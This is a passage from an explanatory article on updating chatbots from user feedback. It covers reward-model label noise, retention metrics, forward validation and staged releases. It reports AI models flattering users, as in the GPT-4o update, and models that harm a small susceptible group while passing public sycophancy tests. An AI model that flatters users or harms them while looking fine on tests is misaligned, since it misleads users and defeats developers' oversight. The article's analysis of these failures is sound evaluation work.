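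Filtering out disputed labels may be more useful for testing than for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model on unanimous pairs and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. Accuracy on unanimous test pairs rose from 67% before training to about 71% for both models, so the noisier training labels did no measurable harm. On test pairs with a single random label, neither model gained more than about one percentage point, because the noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement.

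Meta also capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%. Like a cap on each user's feedback, this can't remove a preference that nearly everyone shares.

### Waiting for a better measure

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction addresses the right problem, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days after starting. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, they were 5% higher. These are only correlations, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. The researchers also warn that retention is much harder than immediate reactions to predict from individual answers.

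Rewarding retention could even encourage the behaviour OpenAI wants to prevent. Participants in the sycophancy experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a company that trained on return visits might get more flattery. The same concern applies to engagement, which Meta used to judge its characters.

A better delayed measure is whether the answer worked. Cursor checks whether an edit stays in the user's code. In an A/B test of Composer, the share of edits that stayed rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Personal advice has no such record, but users can sometimes judge it later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, including some that showed signs of having distorted a user's value judgements or actions. Users approved of these conversations less often, which the paper attributes to the regret that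 users often expressed. Asking people about advice a week later could capture regret that an immediate rating misses, although only some would reply.

### Testing on later feedback

Ordinary held-out data also come from the same weeks as the training data, so an update can do well on them and fail on next month's conversations. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their reward model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example.

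Nie and colleagues found that a reward model can quickly go out of date. A model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of logged-conversation pairs from the batch ending on that date, but only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches, which ran to late December. On pairs from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing. Retraining with each new batch restored the accuracy on that batch.

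*WeightRec* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests each update on later feedback before accepting it. The paper is about recommender systems, which predict the next item a user will choose, but the procedure could also suit chatbots. A language model proposes changes to the recommender's weights. The researchers split the feedback at its median time, calculate each change from the earlier half and accept it only if it improves recommendations on the later half. They call this *forward validation*. They then recalculate each accepted change using all the feedback.

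Testing an update on the feedback used to calculate it is circular. The recommender represents each user and item as a vector, and scores an item by the overlap between the two. One possible update replaces an item's vector with the average vector of the n users who chose it. If the test includes one of those users, their own vector makes up 1/n of the average, which inflates the score compared with a future user's. The distortion is largest for items that few users chose, and if only one did, the test compares that user's vector with itself. Similarly, a reward model can fit a single complaint without learning anything about the next email.

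The researchers also let the language model calculate and test its changes on all the feedback at once. The table shows how often the top ten recommendations included the item a later user chose.

| Version | Beauty products | Films |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.95% | 11.69% |
| Update with forward validation | 4.88% | 12.81% |
| Update without forward validation | 3.78% | 10.38% |

For films, updating without forward validation was worse than not updating. A chatbot developer could use forward validation by training on feedback from the first half of a month and testing on feedback from the second half. This would help to catch a model that had memorised complaints from the first half. It wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery if users in the second half liked it just as much. It also can't validate a correction about writing to one user's boss if that user never writes to the boss again.

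### Deciding whether to release an update

Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm if something goes wrong. Meta usually gave each new version to 10% of users for a week, with another 10% on the current version for comparison. Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and runs coding tests before each release to check for serious regressions. A short cycle is reasonable when users respond to an edit within an hour, but it leaves no time to observe effects that take weeks to appear.

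A staged release detects only what the company measures. Meta's A/B test revealed the problem with its twelfth model because engagement fell. OpenAI's test measured approval and usage, which flattery can increase. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In the calculation where 2% of users are susceptible, average approval rises from 98% to 100% when the model starts to harm those users.

Tests of specific behaviour can fill some of these gaps. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, since it was obvious within two days of release. But Williams and colleagues found that public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour in their models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little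 to reduce the harm. Developers therefore also need to examine answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, and check whether the model gives different advice when only the description of the user changes.

Some useful tests are simple counts. Nie and colleagues track emojis, length and stock phrases through each stage of training, and a count of goodbyes would have shown the change in Meta AI's answers. For an update trained on complaints about emojis at work, a developer could count emojis in answers about work and in other answers, before and after training. The developer would also have to decide beforehand what change in each count would stop the release. Otherwise, it could dismiss a bad result because users liked the new version, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts.
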